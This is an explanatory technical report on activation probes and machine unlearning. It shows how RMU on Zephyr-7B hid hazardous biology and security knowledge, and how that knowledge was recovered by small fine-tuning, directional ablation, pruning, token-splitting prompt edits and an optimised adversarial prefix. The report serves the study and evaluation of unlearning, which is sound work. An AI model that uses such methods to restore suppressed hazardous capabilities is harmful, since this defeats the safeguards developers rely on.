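# When activation probes find no trace of knowledge that a language model still has

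## What a probe reads in a language model, and what it leaves out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether they can read some fact or property from it. One use of probes is to check *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. A model that stops answering questions about a dangerous topic may have lost the answers or may only have stopped giving them. Its outputs alone can't show which, so researchers use probes to examine its internal activity. In several documented cases, models still had the knowledge even though probes did no better, or hardly better, than guessing. Such a *negative probe result* is therefore not proof that the knowledge is gone.

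In one of these cases, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry, and an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). They applied RMU to several open language models, including Zephyr-7B, and trained a probe at every layer to pick the right option. The probes' accuracy was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then took the released Zephyr-7B model, which got 29.9% of the biology questions right after RMU, and trained it a little further on ten examples of text from outside the hazardous topics. Its score rose to 61.6%, close to the 64.4% it had scored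 before unlearning. The model is very unlikely to have learned the answers to about 400 more questions from ten examples on other topics.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its *weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) describes the weights as a representation of past data, which is all that remains of the training, and the activations as representations of data the network has not yet processed.

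Most language models today are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

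Attention, Attn, mostly moves information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention's output is added. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately and often supplies facts. After the last layer, a matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the word "Paris", so the model has to get it from its weights. Some layers add something to the residual stream that gives "Paris" its high score at the output, and a probe can detect this kind of addition.

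*Fine-tuning* changes a finished model's weights by training it further, usually on a small dataset. RMU is a form of fine-tuning. Like other unlearning methods, it uses two datasets: a *forget set*, whose content the model should lose, and a *retain set*, on which the model should stay as it was. For the biology questions, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers on the hazardous topics. Łucki and colleagues took the ten examples in their experiment from a retain set. This report calls knowledge *removed* if it is no longer in the weights, and *hidden* if it is still there but does not show in ordinary use.

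### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model still has the answers to a set of four-option questions. She runs the model on each question, stores the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer and one token position, and labels it with the correct option. Then she fits a classifier of the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of numbers per option. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, $b$ shifts the sums, and the softmax function turns the four results into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct options as much probability as possible on the labelled examples, while the model's own weights stay frozen. This problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, so training can't get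 stuck in a poor local minimum.

A probe should be judged by its accuracy on questions it did not see in training. The residual stream of a large model has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe trained on only a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels, even random ones, and its training accuracy is uninformative. Li and colleagues trained their probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For the 1,273 biology questions, that leaves about 636 in the test set, where random guessing would score between roughly 21.6% and 28.4% about 95% of the time. A result "slightly better than random" has to be above that range to be good evidence that the probe found anything.

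The chance level for a probe has to be chosen carefully. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that paired six names with six tasks, drawn from a pool of 25, and probed for the task paired with one of the names. Random guessing is right 4% of the time if it draws on the whole pool, and 16.7% of the time if it draws only on the six tasks in the list. At the final layer of one model, Pythia-1.4B, the same probe accuracy was 9.6 times the 4% baseline but 2.3 times the 16.7% baseline.

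Researchers mostly keep probes linear because a more flexible classifier may memorise its training examples or work out the answer by itself, and a high score then reflects the probe more than the model. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, cites experiments by Hewitt and Liang that compared each probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. However, a linear probe misses information that the model does not encode linearly, which makes false negatives more likely.

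The *logit lens* does without training altogether. It takes the model's own output step and applies it early, to the stream after a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the computation stopped at that layer. For the multiple-choice questions, Łucki and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the tokens A, B, C and D as the answer; in the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers became readable this way at layer 19. The logit lens uses a fixed matrix and detects only information already in the output's format, whereas a probe learns its own matrix from labelled examples and can find information in any linear arrangement. Barez and colleagues note that middle layers may organise information very differently from the output. Finding nothing with the logit lens is therefore weaker evidence of absence than finding nothing with a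 probe, although the logit lens cannot fail for lack of training data.

Belinkov traces classifiers of this kind to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" a year later, for image classifiers, and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network for recognising objects in photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. No layer can add information about the photograph that was not already in it. Probes on later layers did better because those layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of raw code from an image file. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognise the danger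 only from the picture.

In Belinkov's formal account of probing, a probe's score depends on the choice of classifier and the probing dataset as well as on the model. This gives reason to doubt an inference that he says researchers often made, that low accuracy means the property is absent from the activations or at least not usable there. He also found that hardly anyone had studied how the size and make-up of the probing dataset affect the result. Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude that a property is not encoded because probe accuracy is low.

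### Why the weights can hold more than the activations show

Even a perfect probe reads only activations, and activations cannot show that the weights no longer hold the knowledge. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) gives a general reason for this limit in the case of a network's final activations, and the same argument applies to every layer.

Let $Y$ be the fact in question, say which of four options is correct. Imagine that someone repeats the whole training under each of the four possibilities, so that $Y$ varies and the resulting weights $w$ vary with it. (A finished model is one fixed set of numbers, and without this step there is nothing for the information to be about.) Now choose an input $x$ without looking at $Y$, so that the question does not give the answer away. The activations at layer $\ell$ are then a function of the weights, and whatever they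 carry about $Y$ has come through $w$:

$$Y \rightarrow w \rightarrow h_\ell(x).$$

*Mutual information*, written $I(Y;Z)$, measures in bits how much $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It is two bits if $Z$ settles which of four equally likely options is right, and zero if $Z$ leaves the odds as they were. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no function of $w$ carries more information about $Y$ than $w$ itself does. Hence

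$$I(Y; h_\ell(x)) \le I(Y; w).$$

The same holds for all layers together and for any list of inputs. If a probe beats chance on held-out questions, and neither the prompt nor the probe itself supplied the answers, the weights therefore contain at least some of the information needed to answer them. A probe's failure does not show that the weights lack that information.

A probe can find no trace of a fact that the weights still store. Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes the activation $h = abx$. Training has stored a yes-or-no fact in $a$, which is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. If $b$ is then set to zero, $h$ is 0 for every input, so no probe on $h$ can do better than chance, even though $a$ still stores the fact. Changing $b$ to 0.1 makes $h$ depend on the fact again, and training on other data that passes through $b$ might cause that change even if the data doesn't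 contain the fact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports something similar in networks trained on logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore it, and the weights moved back along almost exactly the same line as the erasure.

There is far more room for this in large networks. According to Golatkar and colleagues, a deep network has many different settings of its weights, a "null space", that give the same final activations on every test sample. Where the weights sit in that space can depend on the training data, and the outputs on those samples will not reveal it. They conclude that a guarantee about outputs, which is easier to give, may be enough against an attacker who can only send queries, because he never sees the position in the null space. This favours looking at activations,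 but they don't count a change as proper forgetting if it only makes information invisible from outside. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, an earlier paper by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), requires that after forgetting, any function of the weights should look as it would for a network that had never trained on the data.

The appropriate standard depends on who can change the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet and allows no fine-tuning can worry less about dormant knowledge. When the weights are public, as they are for Zephyr-7B, anyone can change them.

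Ravulapalli and Chadha explain that the model computes its output scores from the final activations and its answer from those scores, and that information can be lost at each step. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the failure of an ideal probe would be, though real probes are not ideal.

### Four explanations of a negative probe result

A probe on an unlearned model can score near chance for at least four reasons. In the invented examples, a model once learned the opening years of many made-up bridges, and an auditor probes it for whether each bridge opened before or after 1900, so guessing scores 50%.

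1. The weights no longer contain the facts. Suppose the developer discards the model and trains a new one on the same texts minus every page about the bridges. A probe has nothing to find at any layer or with any prompt, and anyone who wants the years back has to teach them from the beginning. Only in this case is the usual reading of a negative result correct. Researchers can test for it more directly by teaching a model some of the deleted facts again and checking whether the others return with them.

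2. The facts are in the weights, but the model did not bring them into the activations for this input. Suppose the model retrieves a bridge's year only when the text calls for a date. The auditor feeds it bare names, and the years never enter the residual stream; the prompt "This bridge opened in the year" would have brought them in. Unlearning can produce the same blank by force. RMU pushes the activations on forget-set text towards one fixed random vector, and if they all reach it, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains, the later layers receive the same input in every case and cannot answer differently.

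3. The facts are in the activations, in a form this probe cannot read. Suppose two numbers in the stream, each either $+1$ or $-1$, have the same sign for bridges from before 1900 and opposite signs for later ones, with all four combinations equally common. The training loss of a linear probe is then lowest when all its weights are zero, and it guesses. Multiplying the two numbers would give the right answer every time. Sometimes the trouble lies in how the researcher words the property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes reached only 62–75% when they had to tell black pieces from white, and 99% when they had to tell "my" pieces from "yours". The form of the answer matters as well: according to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a model can fail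 every multiple-choice question while a decoder that generates free text still recovers the content from its activations.

4. The probe had poor training or too little data. Suppose the auditor has only 80 bridges, 40 for training and 40 for the test, and the stream has 4,000 numbers. A linear probe can fit 40 such vectors perfectly whatever the labels, so it may well settle on quirks of those 40 names. It then gets 22 of the 40 test bridges right, which is no different from guessing, when a probe trained on several thousand bridges might have got 36. Ravulapalli and Chadha name the same limit in their own work, where one comparison of decoders rested on 20 training examples per class. For unlearned knowledge the remedy is not always at hand, because the stock of test questions is finite: an auditor who relies on the WMDP biology set has 1,273 of them to divide between training and testing.

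## RMU on Zephyr-7B: why probes found almost nothing after one layer was scrambled

RMU scrambles the activations that a model computes from hazardous text and leaves nearly all of the model's weights unchanged. Li and colleagues based the method on what they had observed in experiments, that later layers have trouble processing an early layer's activation vectors when those vectors become much longer.

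### The forget loss and the retain loss

RMU uses two copies of the original model, one frozen for comparison and one to train, and requires choosing a layer. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and Li and colleagues chose layer 7. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 and scale it to length one. This vector, $u$, stays the same throughout training.
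2. Run the working copy on a batch of forget-set text. At every token, measure the squared distance between the residual stream after layer 7, $h_7$, and the target $c\,u$, where the number $c$ sets the target's length. The average of these distances is the forget loss.
3. Run both copies on a batch of retain-set text. The average squared distance between their activations after layer 7 is the retain loss.
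4. Adjust weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 to lower a weighted sum of the two losses, then return to step 2 with new text.

In symbols, RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_7 - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_7 - h_7^{\text{original}}\rVert^2 .$$

For Zephyr-7B, $c$ was 6.5 and $\alpha$ was 1,200. A drift of a given size on ordinary text therefore adds 1,200 times as much to the loss as an equal distance from the target on hazardous text. Training alternated between the biology and the computer security forget sets, each with its own random vector.

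Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and computing texts as retain sets, but they used Wikipedia articles for these models. RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because closely related text could reteach the model the unlearned material.

An earlier version of the method steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the topic. Li and colleagues varied the parts of that version and found that it worked by making the activations longer. A random vector of the same length worked equally well, so RMU uses a random target.

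In the released code, RMU changes only one matrix in each of layers 5, 6 and 7, the one that writes the MLP's result into the residual stream. These three matrices contain about 176 million weights, or 2.4% of the model's total. All the other weights, including the attention weights in every layer, are identical to those in the original Zephyr-7B, so any facts stored in layers 0 to 4 and 8 to 31 are still there.

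### The scores and the probe test

Li and colleagues tested the model on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP, computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
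| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

None of the three rival methods in the comparison came close to RMU. The best of them on biology lowered the WMDP score only to 43.8%, and its MMLU score fell to 51.2%. RMU's damage was mostly confined to neighbouring subjects but was severe there, and accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell to the level of guessing.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing on biology. The same held for computer security and for a larger model.

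Sampling error on this test is small. For the 636 held-out biology questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{636}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. For the roughly 990 held-out computer security questions it is 1.4 points. Anyone who picks out the best layer should allow for a little more. If the 32 layers gave independent results, the highest biology score would typically reach about 28.5% by luck alone. (Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is somewhat lower.)

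Sampling error therefore can't explain why the probe missed the knowledge. After brief fine-tuning on unrelated text, the model scored 61.6%, more than 20 standard errors above chance, and a probe that could read even a quarter of that knowledge would have clearly beaten chance too. The small training set is a more serious worry, since it had only about 636 biology questions to fit some four thousand weights per option. But the logit lens, which needs no training, gave a similar result. Łucki and colleagues found that its best layer scored 66.2% on the original model and 31.8% after RMU. So the negative probe result probably described the activations correctly.

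Li and colleagues also concluded from the probe result that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" but alters the model enough to prevent recall. But a page later, in a discussion of attacks, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it works on only three layers. In an appendix, a related model regained its computer security score after they fine-tuned it, which supports this doubt. They intended RMU for a narrower use, in which a company applies it immediately before serving a model over the internet and keeps the weights to itself.

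### A junk vector in the residual stream

On hazardous prompts, the RMU model's activations resemble the original model's through the early layers, then diverge sharply at the input to layer 8 (the output of layer 7), where their length also jumps. The model's replies turn into fragments and rows of blank lines. Roughly, the edited layers add a long "junk" vector, which carries no information about the question, to the residual stream on hazardous text and add almost nothing on other text.

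Individual words trigger the junk. Łucki and colleagues followed one WMDP question token by token and found that the change began at "vir", the first token of "virulence". Before that token, the activations after layer 7 differed from one another as usual. From that token on, almost all of them pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The original model showed no such pattern. Harmless questions can trigger the junk too. When the researchers asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the reply began with sensible advice about washing hands, then recommended "hand sananitizer", and became nonsense within a few lines.

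Long junk does damage because of a step inside every layer. Before attention and again before the MLP, the model makes a copy of the residual stream and rescales it to a standard length. Suppose the useful part of the stream, the signal, has length 10, and the junk has length 300 and lies at right angles to it. The whole vector then has length

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 300^2} \approx 300.2.$$

Rescaling the whole vector to length one shrinks the signal to $10/300.2 \approx 0.033$. Without the junk it would have been 1, so the next layer receives a signal about thirty times weaker. Suppose a neuron in the MLP supplies a fact when its weighted sum of the signal passes 2. If that sum used to be 3, it is now 0.1 plus whatever the junk contributes. Either the neuron stays off, or the junk switches it on regardless of the question.

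A junk length of 300 matches the setting that Li and colleagues used for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. On Zephyr-7B the target length was only 6.5, and the dilution must be much milder. The cosine similarities allow a rough estimate. Suppose two activations share a junk vector of length $j$, and each also has a part of its own, of length $s$, that is unrelated to the other's. Their cosine similarity is then

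$$\frac{j^2}{j^2 + s^2},$$

which equals 0.8 when $j$ is twice $s$. In that case the rescaling weakens the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, a long way from thirty. Much of the harm on Zephyr-7B probably comes from the junk itself, which enters every weighted sum in layers that never met anything like it in training.

The target's length still matters at this smaller scale. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31, always with a target of length $c = 6.5$. Up to layer 10, the activations on hazardous text started out shorter than the target and grew towards its length during training, and the WMDP scores fell. From layer 11 on, the activations were already longer than the target, the forget loss did not converge, and the unlearning largely failed.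 RMU worked at most layers when the target's length increased with that of the original activations.

Dang and colleagues also explain why such a model gives poor answers. They assume that RMU succeeds completely, so that every activation on forget-set text equals the target plus a small random error, $h_7 = c\,u + \epsilon$. If $g$ stands for everything the later layers do, the scores for the next token are approximately

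$$W_U\,g(c\,u) + W_U\,g'(c\,u)\,\epsilon .$$

The first term is the same for every question, and the second is noise. In line with this, they found that the RMU model's highest next-token score was usually lower than the original model's. What a probe could find depends a good deal on how far the assumption holds for the released model, which the ablation experiments below test.

### Why junk alone cannot defeat a linear probe

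It is tempting to stop here and say that the junk drowned out the answers and the probe could not find them. But a linear probe has no difficulty with a constant offset. Suppose a probe with weights $W$ and bias $b$ reads the answers correctly from clean activations $h$, and RMU then adds the same junk vector $j$ to all of them. A new probe with the same weights and the bias $b - Wj$ gives

$$W(h + j) + (b - Wj) = Wh + b,$$

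exactly the old output. Training the probe on the RMU model's activations is enough to find that bias. Nor does it help RMU to shrink the signal, because larger probe weights compensate for that. Even if the junk varied in length from one question to the next, the probe could choose weights at right angles to its direction and ignore it. It would lose one dimension out of 4,096.

So either RMU wiped out the differences between the activations, or there was no answer in them to begin with. *Forget What Comes Next* splits the forget loss in a way that separates the offset from the loss of differences. With $\bar h$ for the mean of $m$ activations on forget-set text,

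$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert h_i - c\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - c\,u\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2 .$$

RMU can move the mean activation onto the target by adding one fixed vector to every activation, which erases nothing. It can reduce the spread around the mean only by making the activations more alike. Suppose the activations start with a mean of zero and a typical length of 3. If the target has length $c = 6.5$, the loss is $6.5^2 + 3^2$, or about 51. Adding a fixed vector cuts it by more than 80%, to 9. With $c = 300$ and activations of length 10, the same step removes 99.9% of the loss. Training can therefore remove most of the loss while the differences between questions survive.

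If they do survive, the probe must have failed because the activations contained no answer. The activations up to layer 7 describe the question, but the model does not appear to have worked out the answer by then, since the logit lens finds no correct answers in the original model before layer 19. The layers in between would normally produce the answers, but after RMU they receive corrupted activations and fail to do so. A probe at layer 5 is therefore too early to find the answer, and by layer 25 the computation has already gone wrong.

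The later layers fail on input that a probe could handle because their weights are fixed. A researcher trains the probe after the junk appears, so the probe adapts to it. Layers 8 to 31 were trained before the junk existed, and RMU did not update them. Fine-tuning lets them adapt, which fits with the model needing so few examples to recover.

If this explanation is right, the later layers should produce the answers again when given clean input. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, describe a way to provide it, called activation stitching. They run a fine-tuned model and its predecessor on the same text, copy the predecessor's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at one layer, and then run the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. This restored behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed across many pairs of models, and it also restored unlearned knowledge.

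For RMU on Zephyr-7B, stitching the original model's layers up to layer 7 onto the RMU model's later layers must reproduce the original's score, because the later layers are identical in the two models. This confirms that layers 8 to 31 are intact, but it gives little evidence about the three edited layers, since the stitched model uses the original versions of them. A better test would remove the scrambling from the residual stream inside the RMU model, using only that model's own weights.

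### Deleting the junk direction

*Directional ablation* does this. A researcher runs the original model and the RMU model on the same hazardous prompts, averages the activations of each, and takes the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference $\hat u$ approximates the direction of the junk. While the RMU model answers new questions, the researcher deletes the component of its activations along that direction:

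$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat u \cdot h)\,\hat u .$$

Ablation requires no weight changes and no training on the answers. The simplest version of the test deleted two directions at every layer, one for biology and one for computer security. The activations moved back towards the original model's, and the model wrote coherent sentences again. Ablation closed about 71% of the gap between the RMU model and the original on the biology questions, and about 45% on the computer security questions.

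The ablated model's new fluency was partly misleading. When asked to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one, and the RMU model printed blank lines. The ablated model replied in a well-formed sentence that no such mutation was known.

Since a sizeable part of the gap remained after the junk was removed, it seemed that RMU had both added junk, which was easy to undo, and done some deeper unlearning that survived the clean-up. This was plausible because RMU changes only what the MLP neurons in layers 5 to 7 write into the residual stream. A neuron that responds to hazardous text may once have written something useful, and if RMU made it write junk instead, deleting the junk would not restore the original contribution. Some preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

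Łucki and colleagues then repeated the test, computing a separate direction for each layer instead of one for the whole model. They used multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the forget-set papers, and discarded a few tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, whose activations are unusual enough to distort the averages. For comparison, the original model scored 64.4% in their measurements.

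| Ablation on the RMU model | WMDP biology | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 0% |
| One direction, at all layers | 54.2% | 70% |
| Layer 7's direction, at layer 7 only | 56.7% | 78% |
| A separate direction for each layer | 64.7% | 101% |

With a separate direction for each layer, the model scored 0.3 points above the original, a difference of about four questions, which is too small to be meaningful. Łucki and colleagues report that ablation at layers 5, 6 and 7 alone recovered all of the knowledge. The single direction had evidently missed some of the disturbance that the edited layers add, because the disturbance does not point the same way in all three.

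In biology, the apparent deep unlearning disappears under the better test. If layers 5 to 7 had lost contributions that the model needs for these questions, deleting a few directions could not have restored the full score. In computer security, where more than half of the gap had seemed to come from deep unlearning, layer-by-layer ablation raised the score from 27.7% to 41.6%, against 42.6% for the original model. The remaining one-point difference is about 20 of the 1,987 questions, roughly the size of the sampling error. RMU may still have destroyed some things that four-option questions don't measure, since picking the right letter is easier than writing out a correct answer, as the reply about influenza suggests.

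The result for layer 7 alone helps to explain the probe's failure. In that experiment the RMU model ran undisturbed through layer 7, junk and all, and Łucki and colleagues removed a single direction from its activations there. What remained in the stream was enough for the unchanged later layers to answer 56.7% of the questions correctly. The activations had therefore not collapsed onto the target, and what was left of them was much more than the small random error that Dang and colleagues assume. A linear probe at layer 7 could have disregarded that one direction just as easily. It found almost nothing because the later layers had yet to do their part. (This relies on the logit lens for the point at which answers appear. A linear probe on the original model at layer 7 would be a more direct check.)

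After ablation, the answers are readable again at the end of the network. Apart from the rescaling, the model's output step reads the final activations linearly. The ablated model picks the right letter for 64.7% of the questions, so a linear probe on its last layer could in principle do as well. Li and colleagues' probe scored near 25% at that layer, on a model that differs only in still having the junk.

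### Could the knowledge have come from the original model?

The directions in these experiments come from a comparison with the original model, which still has all the hazardous knowledge. They are unlikely to put that knowledge back into the RMU model, since each direction is a plain average over other questions, and the same few vectors are used for all 1,273 biology questions. Łucki and colleagues also tested this by computing the directions from the RMU model alone, comparing its activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. The ablated model scored 52.5% with Wikipedia articles as the harmless text and 54.6% with MMLU questions. Directions computed without the original model therefore close at least about two thirds of the gap.

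The remaining third is probably due to flaws in the directions. The difference between hazardous and harmless text contains both the junk and the ordinary difference between biology and other subjects, so ablation deletes some of each. The MMLU scores support this explanation, since they fell by about three to five points in these versions and hardly at all when the directions came from the original model.

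Łucki and colleagues also found that deleting weights can bring knowledge back. They identified the 0.9% of the model's weights that mattered on the hazardous text but not on MMLU, and set them to zero. The biology score rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. Since deleting weights adds no facts about viruses to a model, the deleted weights must have been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a variant of RMU meant to be harder to undo. It argues that RMU's training signal has large components along the directions in which activations vary most, and that changes there are easy to reverse. The variant therefore takes its input-dependent training signal only from directions in which activations vary little.

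### Changing only the prompt

Since particular tokens trigger the junk, a researcher can also avoid it without editing the released model's weights or activations. For each token in each WMDP question, Łucki and colleagues measured how closely the activation after layer 7 aligned with the junk direction. Wherever the alignment passed a threshold, they inserted a space or a symbol such as a tilde to break the word into unfamiliar pieces, so "microbe" might become "mi cro^b e". Random symbols at regular intervals had made little difference, but with targeted insertions the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Li and colleagues had probed the activations produced by the normally spelled questions, but the same model was evidently computing many of the answers when the spelling was altered.

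Besides the probes, Li and colleagues had offered another piece of evidence for robustness. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of odd tokens that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. On the original Yi-34B, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps for each of two hazardous prompts. The RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. Dang and colleagues trace this failure to the same junk activations that explain the probe result, so it isn't independent support for that result. GCG selects which tokens to swap by calculating how a small change in each would affect the output. If the activations after layer 7 stay close to $c\,u$ whatever the tokens are, that effect is close to zero, and the search has little to guide it.

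To get around this obstacle, Łucki and colleagues placed the string before the question, so that it could act before the first hazardous word, and rewarded strings that brought the activations at layers 5 to 7 closer to the original model's. Using only six WMDP questions for optimisation, they found a prefix that raised the biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

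## RMU after a little fine-tuning: how much came back, and was it the old knowledge?

Deleting a direction from the activations leaves the weights unchanged, so it can add little that the model did not already have. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a higher score afterwards may come from old knowledge or from something the training supplied. Łucki and colleagues tried to limit this ambiguity by training on text that had little to do with the hazardous questions. They consider unlearning to have failed if training on such text, or any method that leaves the weights unchanged, restores a significant part of the accuracy.

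### Ten examples against three methods

To compare RMU with other methods, they trained two more versions of Zephyr-7B. A language model turned the biology papers into multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each hazardous question with its correct answer and one of 80 stock refusals. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a common form of safety training, uses both replies and teaches the model to prefer the refusal. *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO), an unlearning method, uses only the correct answer and makes it less likely. If $r(y)$ is the probability of a reply $y$ in the trained model divided by its probability in the original, the two losses are, up to constant factors,

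$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r(\text{refusal}) - \beta\log r(\text{answer})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log r(\text{answer})\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. DPO can lower its loss by making refusals more likely while the correct answer stays nearly as likely as before, whereas NPO has to make the answer itself less likely. Both versions also trained on harmless material to protect their general ability.

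The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology score after unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| Logit lens on biology, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Biology after fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Share of the gap closed | 92% | 66% | 80% |
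| Biology after pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The three models look alike at the output, but the DPO model computes many correct answers at some earlier layer and loses them before the end. (The paper's running text gives 56% for DPO's logit lens, which would make the contrast larger.) Anyone judging by the logit lens would have picked RMU as the most thorough method, but it was the easiest to reverse.

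NPO came second on the logit lens but resisted fine-tuning best, so the lens ranking was not simply the reverse of the fine-tuning ranking. With only three methods, the safest conclusion is that a clean lens reading did not indicate how quickly the knowledge would return. RMU's weakness probably has to do with how little it changes. Its effect depends on three layers adding junk when certain words appear, and a small update can undo that effect by stopping the junk or letting later layers work despite it.

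Recovery increased with more data, and all three models recovered fully with 1,000 retain-set examples. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set raised RMU to 62.4%, NPO to 47.4% and DPO to 57.3%.

Łucki and colleagues also applied *pruning*, which deletes weights that matter on hazardous text but not on MMLU, to the other two models, removing 2.0% of the weights for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. NPO again recovered least. They took this as a sign of deeper unlearning, though NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. NPO had no such advantage on computer security. Logit-lens accuracy there was 30.0% for RMU, 29.6% for NPO and 39.2% for DPO, and fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised all three to between 40.0% and 41.7%, close to the original 42.6%.

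### RMU variants with a moving target

Ordinary RMU pushes all activations on hazardous text towards one point. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tried a variant in which each text has its own target, made of its original activation plus a fixed vector:

$$h_7^{\text{target}} = h_7^{\text{original}} + c\,v .$$

They applied this to the average activation over a text's tokens. They chose $v$ to be either a random direction or one that a linear probe had learned, for example by telling true answers from false ones. If training reached the target exactly, the only change at layer 7 would be a constant offset, which disrupts the later layers but not a linear probe.

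The original Zephyr-7B scored 63.9% on the biology questions in their measurements.

| Added vector | No intervention | Logit lens, last layer | Five forget-set examples | Pruning | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 49.9% | 63.8% |
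| Refusal | 26.2% | 26.6% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 62.5% |

The logit lens failed at every layer of these models, while pruning raised their scores by 21 to 30 points. Dang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of pruning settings and reported the best, so part of the gain is luck. But the standard error on 1,273 questions is only about 1.4 points, so choosing the best of 25 can't produce gains this large.

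Fine-tuning also gave false negatives. The truthfulness version stayed at chance after fine-tuning on five hazardous papers, although deleting one direction per layer brought it to within about a point of the original model's score. This may be partly because the training damaged it, since its MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4%. Training these models on Wikipedia articles restored nothing. An auditor who checked the truthfulness version with the logit lens and brief fine-tuning would have gotten two negative results for a model that still had the knowledge.

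### School mathematics and six versions of Llama-3-8B

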